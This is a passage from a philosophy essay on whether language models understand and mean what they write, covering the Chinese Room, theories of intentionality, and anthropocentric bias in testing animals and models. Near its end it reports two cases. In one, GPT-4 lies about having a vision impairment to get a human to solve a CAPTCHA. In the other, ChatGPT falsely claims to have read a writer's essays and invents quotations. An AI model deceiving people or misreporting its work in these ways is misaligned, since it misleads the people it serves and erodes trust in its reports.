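Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. The dispute is then about what counts as understanding. If understanding is the ability to converse well, the room understands, because the thought experiment stipulates that it converses well. For Searle, good conversation is only evidence of understanding, and other evidence can outweigh it. If a robot behaved just like a person, he would attribute mental states to it until he learned that it ran on a formal program.

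The inventor Ray Kurzweil objects to Searle that a brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are also meaningless in themselves. If having meaningless parts were a reason to deny that a system understands, we would have to deny that people understand. Searle has a reason to treat the cases differently, because he believes he has described someone who runs the program without understanding Chinese. But that description is the Chinese Room itself, so his answer to this objection succeeds only if his answer to the systems reply does.

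### Original and derived intentionality

According to Searle, we say that doors "know" when to open because we extend our own *intentionality* to the things we make. Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, the way beliefs, desires and other mental states are directed at things in the world.

An encyclopedia article about leopards has *derived* intentionality, meaning that it is about leopards because people wrote it and read it that way. A visitor's fear that a leopard is near seems to be about leopards without anyone interpreting it, which philosophers call *original* intentionality. For Searle, whatever intentionality computers appear to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use them. The symbols in the room are about a hamburger to the people outside, and the man's work with the symbols adds no intentionality of its own.

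If this is correct, the man's understanding of English is both a familiar example and the kind of state on which the meaning of books, signs and computer output depends.

### The coin detector that went to Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that human intentionality is derived too. His example is the "two-bitser", the device in an American drinks machine that checks whether a coin is a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into state Q, and we call these cases mistakes. But the device responds to the discs and the quarters in the same way. It counts as a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a reliable detector of quarters and discs, only because its designers and users want it to detect quarters.

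Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama, where the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder has chosen it because it accepts quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so ordinary vending machines accept both. The state that used to mean *US quarter here* now means *quarter-balboa here*, and accepting a US quarter has become a mistake, though nothing inside the device has changed. If the device had arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, at least until somebody saw a use for it.

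Few people object to this conclusion about a vending machine. To extend it to people, Dennett asks readers to imagine that they want to see the twenty-fifth century, so they hibernate until 2401 and leave a robot to protect them. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots, so it must make its own plans, and it may take up projects that its sleeping owner would hate. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the intentionality of all its plans derives from its owner. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that natural selection has designed to preserve their genes. We would then be in the robot's position, and our intentionality would be just as derived.

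This is a good argument against anyone who denies that the robot really thinks *because* something else designed it for a purpose. It is weaker against Searle, whose objection is to programs rather than artefacts. He expects that a manufactured copy of a nervous system would think if it were sufficiently like ours.

The word "derived" also seems to change its meaning during the argument. The encyclopedia's content is derived because people interpret the book. Natural selection doesn't interpret anyone, and Dennett insists that it has no foresight and represents nothing. So our thoughts may get their content from a history of selection without getting it from an interpreter, and a defender of original intentionality could accept that. Dennett would not be satisfied, because he thinks that even given this history, some questions about content have no answer. On his view, there may be no deeper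 fact about what a person's thought means in an unusual case, just as there is none about the two-bitser on its first day in Panama.

The same point supports the case for the robot, though, because its owner is asleep and isn't interpreting its plans. Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett criticises, accepted that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett replied that if learning can do this during one lifetime, natural selection can do it over many generations. Neither view implies that the states of a factory-built robot will always have only borrowed content.

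### A rulebook that models nothing

In *Understanding without Consciousness* (February 2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that language models do understand what they write. In their view, the room only simulates understanding because its rulebook is too primitive to contain any model of how meanings in Chinese are related.

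Schank's programs had a similar limitation, because they relied on restaurant scripts that people wrote by hand. A language model learns from text how concepts are related, and uses these relations to respond to new contexts. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi regard this sensitivity to the structure of meaning as real understanding. They argue that conscious experience is one way to access meaning, but that meaning itself doesn't require it.

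Researchers have some evidence that models contain more than pairs of questions and answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a study of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that Dallas is in. By tracing patterns of activity inside the model, the researchers found that it first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A rulebook that paired this question with "Austin" would have no intermediate step about Texas. The method works only for some prompts, so it doesn't tell us how much of a model's behaviour has this structure.

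Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi put more weight on a statistical pattern from quantum physics that they find in both human and machine-written texts. The pattern is much weaker evidence because, as they concede, a program that pasted together pieces of existing texts would produce it too. They also concede that their main argument doesn't need it.

Searle meant his argument to cover every program, so we can give the man the program of a modern language model. He would have to do an enormous amount of arithmetic by hand, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if the original room failed because of its rulebook, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the room lacks understanding, since he would be just as ignorant with a good rulebook. The story would still show that someone can run a program for Chinese without learning Chinese, but it would no longer show that no program could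 make a system understand.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also maintain that if something reproduces every behaviour associated with a mental ability, we shouldn't call its performance a mere simulation. This is hard to reconcile with their calling the room's answers a simulation, because Searle stipulates that those answers are as good as a native speaker's. They could reply that such a crude rulebook would never produce answers that good. This is plausible, since Schank's programs could deal with only a few questions about each story, but it would mean that the room Searle describes couldn't exist.

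It would be better to say that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on how good they are. Keller and Eisenmann report a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that separates these two standards. On an ability-based account, a machine understands if it performs well enough, so Searle's room understands Chinese. On a model-based account, it also needs suitable internal representations, so we can't judge whether the room understands Chinese until we have read the rulebook.

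### How far the argument reaches

Neither of these standards mentions consciousness, which Searle later made central. By 2010 he described the Chinese Room's conclusion as being about consciousness as well as intentionality, a shift that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The man in the room is conscious while he works on the Chinese symbols, so there must be more to his grasp of English than being conscious.

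Roman Krzanowski, in the journal Philosophical Problems in Science (2025), argues for the same conclusion with the example of a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean something only to people who can read them. Krzanowski thinks that the copier lacks a commitment to something that can be true or false in the copier's own judgment, and that current language models lack this too. Searle explains the difference by saying that brains have certain causal powers, which he compares to the chemistry of photosynthesis and leaves to science to identify.

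So the thought experiment gives us a good reason to deny that the man understands Chinese as he understands English. It is also a strong argument that good answers don't guarantee understanding of the human kind, although it won't convince someone who accepts the systems reply. This seems sufficient for the simple programs of Searle's time, which few people would now defend.

Searle's Chinese Room doesn't give us a condition on all meaning. The story in the room is about a hamburger even though the man can't read it, so the symbols have content that he fails to understand. To get a general condition, we would need the further premise that nothing means anything unless it has what Searle has when he reads English. Searle doesn't seem to believe this himself. A monkey presumably doesn't understand its own calls in much the way he understands English, but he finds it completely natural to attribute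 intentionality to monkeys, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He even allows that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of something else.

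## Whether meaning requires intentions, beliefs or a shared human life

Searle was willing to attribute intentionality to monkeys, but other philosophers have set conditions that a monkey seems to fail. Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of fairly complex intentions towards an audience. Donald Davidson held that a creature without language can't believe anything. Wittgenstein remarked that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think.

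### What Grice asked of a speaker

Grice developed his account of *speaker meaning*, what a person means by an utterance, by rejecting simpler accounts. Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't notice it. Herod, by contrast, acts openly when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. Grice still denies that Herod is telling her so, because the head is enough to show that John is dead, whatever she thinks Herod intends.

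Telling someone something therefore takes three intentions. The speaker intends the hearer to believe it, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing it.

A vervet that met Grice's conditions would want other monkeys to believe that a leopard is near, and to believe it partly because they recognise that it wants them to. We can explain why monkeys run up a tree without assuming such an intention. It is also doubtful that a two-year-old who shouts "dog!" has one, which suggests that Grice described a sophisticated way of meaning something rather than the only way.

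Grice hoped to explain what words mean through what speakers mean by them, but the two can differ, as when a learner of English picks the wrong word. The dispute about chatbots is mostly about what the words mean.

### The case against chatbot text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue about literal meaning, the meaning that words have on a particular occasion:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable communicative intentions and other attitudes.
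2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so her hearers take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. If that judgment is right, her intention settles what "bat" meant, even though her hearers find another interpretation more natural.

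Many words in a chatbot's paragraph aren't ambiguous like this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and different communities have different conventions for them. In Canada, "there is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in Britain it may be about a car. Something has to connect a speaker's words with one set of conventions rather than another, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this requires the speaker's own intentions and beliefs.

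The intentions they require are much simpler than Grice's. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat. Her implicit intention amounts to the fact that one concept, not the other, led her to speak. A child can have intentions like this without knowing what a convention is.

They argue that language models fail even this easier test. The software that cuts text into tokens picks out common strings of characters, not units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same number in both senses. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network marks its numbers as standing for words. Training only teaches a language model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens.

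The point about "bat" holds only for the model's input. Later layers represent the two senses differently, which is how the models that Braun and colleagues tested could draw the right picture for both senses of most ambiguous words. A model with one internal state for the animal and another for the cricket bat has something rather like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these states are still about patterns of tokens, not animals. That may be so, but they would then need to explain what makes an inner state about an animal, and the ambiguity of "bat" would no longer support their argument.

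Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbot text seems meaningful. If an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to look like Sita's sentence, a passer-by would automatically read it, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, the reader takes the word to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to be true.

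### Saying what nobody intended

Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that three claims can't all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people.

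Their best evidence is slips of the tongue. Someone in a trivia contest means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats belong to the family Felidae". The answer is false and loses the point, even though the contestant didn't intend to say "rats" or talk about rats. Similarly, a doctor might send a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

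Stone and Stojnić explain slips with a standard psychological model of speech. A concept automatically and unconsciously activates several related words in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and the most active word is selected, even if it is the wrong one. In their view, this selection, not the speaker's intention, determines which word the speaker has uttered, and that word has its ordinary meaning. The account also covers Sita, because the word selected in her case was the one for the animal. So it gives the right result for both Sita and the contestant, while the appeal to intentions works only for Sita.

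A defender of intentions could answer that the contestant at least intends to speak English. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that such general intentions are often not enough, and that specific ones are needed. If a general intention is enough for the contestant, the first premise is much weaker than it looked, and it is less clear why a machine must have one. Stone and Stojnić observe that we count a chess program's output as moves, although the program has no intention of following the rules of chess.

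Pronouns are more difficult. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle which one is meant. Stone and Stojnić respond that rules of language determine more of what pronouns refer to than people suppose. Their example, from the linguist Andrew Kehler, is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher, and the speaker may immediately say they meant Thatcher.

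This shows that intentions don't always decide what a pronoun refers to, but the rules don't always decide it either. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. We can use the rule to work out whom she poked only once we know how the two halves connect, and we can't learn that from the sentence alone. Perhaps the sentence would have no definite content if a chatbot produced it. But a text isn't meaningless because it has a few pronouns that lack a definite reference, and the chatbot's claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain contains no pronouns.

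### Joining a language that already exists

If a machine's words have content without intentions behind them, that content needs another source. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words do. Grindrod accepts that a model trained only to predict missing words probably has no contentful mental states, since its task is about text and not about the world. But speakers don't invent their language each time they talk. Emma Borg has argued that intentions may be needed to set up a convention but not every time someone follows it.

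Grindrod develops this with the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. A community keeps a body of information about each thing it names. Some people, the *producers*, can meet the thing and recognise it, so they can add to and correct the information. *Consumers* only receive the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and they can all still refer to him. A language model could be a consumer of every name it uses. It has stored a great deal of the relevant information, since it can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase its answers.

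Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly to settle which of several people with the same name the speaker is talking about. Grindrod drops this requirement, which leaves a real gap, and suggests that other things, such as how the conversation continues, might settle the reference instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, and that if a famous boxer dominates the training text, a bank's chatbot might refer to the boxer when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This seems the wrong result, but it counts against a theory on which the training text alone determines reference, since the bank's records and the customer's own messages also connect the name with the customer.

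Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory that a word gets its content from what earlier uses of it did for speakers and hearers, rather than from a mental state that accompanies it.

A thought experiment by Hattiangadi and Schoubye seems to count against all such borrowing. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the text were otherwise the same, a model would learn exactly the same weights from it as from English. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning rather than to meaning itself. But Putnam's two speakers in 1750 could also have been alike on the inside while their word "water" applied to different liquids. If their histories can explain that difference, identical weights don't rule out a similar difference in meaning between models.

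None of this shows that a model understands its words. Minds are also still needed, because consumers depend on producers. If no user of a language had ever recognised anything, there would be no content to pass on.

### Davidson's argument about belief

A vervet can't borrow content from a human language, so if it means anything in Grice's sense, it needs beliefs and intentions of its own. Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that animals without language have neither:

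1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
3. So a creature without a language has no beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with the example of surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty it and find none, I may be surprised. He thinks this requires me to notice a contrast between what I believed and what I have now found out, and so to have a belief about my earlier belief. For the second premise, he says that we get the idea that a belief can be false by comparing our own view of something with the view of another person who is talking about it. He compares this to working out an object's distance by sighting it from two places. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that conversation is the only source of this idea.

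Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks what the dog believes about the tree. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, or the tree that the cat climbed last time. We have no idea how to decide whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson thinks that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees.

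These questions show that an English sentence fits the dog's state badly, but not that the state has no content. Its content may be coarser than anything we have words for. Davidson grants that we have no better way to explain the barking than by the dog's beliefs and desires, but says that someone ignorant of engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile the same way. An engineer can explain the missile without mentioning beliefs or desires. Nobody can yet do this for the dog, though that might only reflect how little we know about dogs.

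The main weakness is in the first premise. When the dog finally spots the cat in the maple, it runs to the maple. To do this, the dog has to register first that the cat is in one place and then that the cat is in another, but it doesn't have to register that it was wrong. Correcting a mistake and thinking about mistakes are different abilities, and Davidson's coin example shows only that adults usually have both.

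Infants may be a counterexample to the second premise. Davidson says that a week-old baby is not a rational creature, which is easy to accept, but a one-year-old is a harder case. In a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that really held the toy, as if they had expected her to look where she had left it. If so, they have some grasp of false belief when they can say only a few words. However, attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, and infants of that age already understand some speech, so I wouldn't rely on these findings to argue against Davidson.

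Learning to talk is a harder problem for Davidson. A child who learns the word "cup" presumably notices that someone is talking about the cup, and if there are no beliefs before language, this noticing must be something other than a belief. Davidson later conceded that we lack a good vocabulary for the stage between having no thoughts and having them.

Davidson's argument counts more strongly against dogs than against chatbots, because a chatbot at least produces sentences. Davidson could still exclude a chatbot that has only processed text, since it has never looked at a cup with someone else and compared their views of it.

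### How much like a human being

Wittgenstein's remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggest a broader condition than language. Section 281 restricts talk of sensation, sight and consciousness to living human beings and what resembles them, and section 360 does the same for thinking. An argument against machine understanding might use them like this:

1. It makes sense to say that something thinks or understands only if it is a human being or sufficiently like one.
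2. Machines are not sufficiently like human beings.
3. So it makes no sense to say that machines think or understand.

Only the first premise is Wittgenstein's. He presents it as a remark about how we use words, not as a discovery about machines. In section 281, he explains resembling a human being as *behaving* like one and doesn't mention being made of flesh.

For Wittgenstein, how closely something must resemble a person depends on the word we apply to it. He says we can't make sense of a stone being in pain, but we have no such difficulty with a wriggling fly. A fly is not much like a person, so for pain a little of the right behaviour is enough. Other words require more. We say a dog is afraid that its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow, because nothing a dog does would count as fearing a beating tomorrow in particular.

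We then have to ask which behaviour matters for the word "understand". Wittgenstein discusses a pupil who is learning to continue a series of numbers. In his view, we can say that the pupil understands mainly because he can go on correctly, against a background of training and practice, and not because of some process in his mind at that moment. A chatbot is strikingly like us in this respect. But Wittgenstein also thought of speaking as part of other activities. In his simplest example of a language, a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings one. A program that only exchanges text takes part in our conversation but not in work like building. The vervet, which climbs a tree when it hears the call, shares more of the action but almost none of the conversation. The *Investigations* gives no way to add these resemblances up, and I doubt there is one.

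The first premise is also a weak reason to deny that machines understand, because, like Malcolm's principle about ordinary language, it would allow them to count as understanding if people came to say seriously that they do. Saying it casually would not be enough, since Wittgenstein adds that we also say that dolls think, and nobody concludes that they do.

### From an answer to a mind

Many people already talk about chatbots in this way, and Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that they are right. Of the three claims that can't all be true, they reject the one that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They don't redefine any mental words to do so. Their argument starts from what a user can observe:

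1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions have intentions behind them.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

Their full list of connections also includes goals and reasoning, and they conclude that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. ChatGPT might never feel hunger, but a person who never felt it would still be a person.

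Cappelen and Dever claim only that answers are *evidence* of knowledge, which they insist isn't functionalism, the view that having a mental state is a matter of its role in producing behaviour. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect Jones, even though Jones could be innocent. Similarly, they think the Chinese Room shows at most that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew. To show more, a sceptic has to name something the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

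Cappelen and Dever reverse such objections. When a sceptic says that ChatGPT can't make assertions because it lacks the concept of truth, they reply that it plainly does make assertions, so if these require the concept of truth, it has the concept. This reasoning can be legitimate. Suppose we have Smith's signed confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun. Unless the objector has good evidence that Smith didn't own one, we should conclude that he did. But the reply is only as strong as the case that ChatGPT makes assertions, and evidence that it lacks the concept of truth could weaken that case, just as we might start to doubt the confession if a thorough search turned up no gun.

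The same argument works against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. Someone could accept the premise, hold that ChatGPT's answers mean something, and conclude that ChatGPT has communicative intentions. So a concept learned from human beings, with all its human conditions, doesn't exclude machines until someone shows that machines fail those conditions.

### Objections to the whole hog

The argument then depends on its opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people can tell what has a mind with well over 99% accuracy. We don't think refrigerators have minds, for example, and we don't mistake our friends for furniture. They compare theorists who want a definition of understanding first to a biologist who won't look at frogs without a theory of frogs. We also don't need a theory of language to find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, because we can ask some Mandarin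 speakers to talk to her.

But our good record comes from a world in which almost everything that talked was a person. A birdwatcher who always identifies ducks correctly may still be fooled by a decoy. Chatbots may fool us in a similar way, because developers train them on human writing and their output has many of the signs we rely on. Cappelen and Dever reply that we also recognise minds in fictional creatures that look nothing like us. That shows that our judgment is flexible, but it doesn't show that it is accurate, because a fictional creature has a mind if its author gives it one. Biologists could find frogs without a theory, but whalers who also lacked a theory mistook whales for fish.

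The word "answers" is also ambiguous. We say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum without supposing that it knows any arithmetic. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this thin sense, it doesn't follow that it knows anything, and if it answers them as a person does, the first premise assumes much of what the sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever respond that teachers infer knowledge from answers whenever they set a test, and that if Claude, a rival chatbot, didn't know any geography, its long run of correct answers would be a mystery. This is a fair point against anyone who calls the answers a fluke, but a weaker one against someone who says that the model carries reliable information about geography, as an atlas does, and asks what belief adds. Presumably belief adds something about how the model uses the information, and to find out what, we would have to look inside the model or test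 it much more widely.

Stone and Stojnić raise a similar objection about intentions. Developers tune a chatbot to produce text that scores well with a model of human raters' preferences, and that model may favour certain words regardless of what they mean in context. Stone and Stojnić ask what a communicative intention could be in such a system, and find no answer in Cappelen and Dever.

One of the examples that Cappelen and Dever collect suggests an answer. In a safety test, GPT-4 sent a worker on the site TaskRabbit a request to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote back that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. When the testers prompted it to explain its reasoning, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. In a person, we would call this an intention to make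 someone believe something. But GPT-4's explanation is also text produced on request, so it is weaker evidence of an intention than the same words from a person with nothing to gain by them.

Chatbots can be wrong about themselves. Stone and Stojnić recount how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word and quoted lines that it said had stuck with it, though she had never written them. Cappelen and Dever are right that such failures don't prove the absence of a mind, since children make things up all the time. But the failures do affect the second premise, because they show where we can't infer what a system knows or does from what it says. When ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France, a user can reasonably conclude that it knows some geography, but Guinzburg would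 have been wrong to conclude from its assurances that it was reading her essays. Cappelen and Dever quote an assurance of the same kind, ChatGPT's statement that it always aims to give truthful answers.

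## When a human standard for mental words is a mistake

Anyone who takes a chatbot's inventions as proof that it has no mind is holding it to a standard that people fail too. Researchers have made similar mistakes about animals. Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), distinguishes three ways of wrongly treating human beings as the standard for other minds:

- *Methodological anthropocentrism* affects the choice of tests. Researchers give animals tasks that people are good at, without considering how the animals live or what they do well.
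- *Evaluative anthropocentrism* is the attitude that animals are intelligent, interesting or valuable only if they behave like us.
- *Semantic anthropocentrism* affects definitions. Someone takes a vague psychological word and sets its boundary at the level of human ability.

Buckner compares the semantic form to a bias in how we apply the word "bald", which has no exact boundary. We may set a lower limit on how many hairs a person can have and still count as bald after thinking of the actor Patrick Stewart than after thinking of the singer Cher.

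A psychologist may have a good reason to reserve a word for what people can do, but this is much harder to defend when it comes with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Buckner calls this combination *anthropofabulation*, because people confabulate about their own abilities, meaning they make things up without realising it. For example, they give careful reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened.

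### What chimpanzees know about other minds

Buckner's main example is *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees have it. Both sides accept that chimpanzees have had some success responding to what others can see when competing, but have mostly failed when cooperating. Some researchers think success in competition is enough for a theory of mind. The sceptics Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli require an animal to reason about a mental state across very different situations. They think the same results show only that chimpanzees are good at reading behaviour, such as which way another animal is facing.

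More experiments have only deepened the disagreement. As with Putnam's robot, part of the question seems to call for a decision about a word.

Penn and Povinelli propose that one animal represents another's mental state if it has an internal state that goes along with the other's "in a generally reliable manner". They don't say how reliable the link must be. If it had to be perfect, nobody could ever be wrong about someone else's mood. It may not even have to be very reliable. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee has an internal state that makes it flee when a dominant one seems angry. If fleeing needlessly does little harm but missing real anger can be fatal, the chimpanzee is better off with a state that often gives false alarms. Those false alarms wouldn't show that it can't represent anger.

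Povinelli and his colleagues set the standard for theory of mind at what human children can do by about age five. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't use this ability in most of their everyday dealings, and that adults handle social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". So theory of mind, as he defines it, explains little of what people do, and none of the everyday social skill they probably share with chimpanzees.

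Buckner judges a definition by how many cases it covers and how much we learn from it about each. A demanding definition covers few cases. It may suit someone studying what makes human beings unique, but it is less useful for studying whether living in a large dominance hierarchy makes animals better at understanding one another.

As a safeguard, Buckner recommends a rule from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. He complained that philosophers' theories required thinking too subtle for children and ordinary adults, let alone animals. Buckner infers that a test should be fair to both people and animals, and that ordinary people should be able to pass it.

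Many comparisons of apes with humans have been unfair. Experimenters have compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans, and apes on their own with children whose parents were nearby. In 1996, Povinelli and a colleague reported that their chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tasks. Other chimpanzees passed some of the same tasks in 2008, perhaps because they had more experience working with people.

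Hume's rule doesn't tell us how old the children in a comparison should be. If we compare chimpanzees with six-month-old babies, we will almost certainly find theory of mind in both species or in neither, and if we compare them with twenty-year-olds, we will find it only in humans. Buckner suggests using children too young to have had the kind of upbringing that no experimenter could give an animal. This is reasonable, but it only narrows the choice of definitions, and it doesn't show that chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

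People can make the same mistake with the word "means". A vervet monkey may lack the three intentions that Grice required of a speaker, but a two-year-old may lack them too, and we still say that the child means something by her words.

### Unfair tests for language models

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two related errors about machines. It distinguishes a system's *performance*, how well it does on a task, from its *competence*, what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a competent student who is very nervous may perform badly.

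*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that poor performance always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. When Lampinen gave language models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

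Defenders of language models can also take this too far, because they can nearly always find an excuse for a failure. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool. To decide who is right, we need evidence about counting that doesn't come from the failures themselves, such as whether a model with a counting tool can solve the shuffled puzzles.

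*Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one. If the procedure works for new sums, the model can add. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. So how a system gets its answers can matter, as it did for the rulebook in the Chinese Room, but the system doesn't have to get them the way a person would.

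Someone might object that we have no standard but the human one, because human beings are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to begin by comparing the models with ourselves, but they would use human abilities to decide what to look for, not as conditions a model has to meet. They add that if we define an ability partly by the biology that underlies it in people, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant. Human thought isn't the only possible starting point, since Pamela Lyon would start from the needs of living things.

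### Seeing a mind in fluent text

The opposite error is to treat human-like writing as sufficient evidence of a human-like mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* introduces the term *linguistic pareidolia* for this, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Readers may still sense a mind behind a text even when they know it came from a computer.

People easily get the impression that something has a mind. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving geometric shapes saw pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. If so, our sense that something has a mind is prone to false alarms for the same reason as the chimpanzee's sense that another is angry. This is another reason to doubt that our judgments about what has a mind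 are as accurate as Cappelen and Dever claim.

An impression we form too readily can still be correct. We are quick to see faces, for example, but most of the faces we see are real. The researchers who coined the term "linguistic pareidolia" accept that some mental descriptions of machines may be right. Calling a user's impression linguistic pareidolia therefore can't show that a chatbot has no mind. We would first have to show that the user's evidence was insufficient.

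Someone could also make both errors at once, by defining understanding according to an exaggerated idea of human understanding and then attributing it to a chatbot because it writes well. Buckner considers this the worst combination. It can happen because the exaggeration affects how we define a word, while the readiness to see minds affects how we interpret the evidence.

### Robins, penguins and language models

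It might seem safer to look inside language models and compare what we find with human judgements. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* for everyday categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. Their data, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, came from three well-known 1970s studies in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance.

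The researchers compared these data with the vectors for the same words in more than 40 language models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't access their vectors.

To test whether the models divide things up as people do, the researchers used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort each model's vectors by similarity into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched the categories, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors at a model's input and about 0.55 for those at its best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

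The models matched people much less well on typicality. If a model organised birds as people do, its vector for "bird" would be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". Shani and colleagues correlated this closeness with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 would mean no relation. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind that chatbots use scored below 0.15.

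The third comparison was about efficiency. A few broad categories are simple, but they group unlike things together. Many narrow ones keep similar things together, but they are more complicated. Shani and colleagues add up the two costs:

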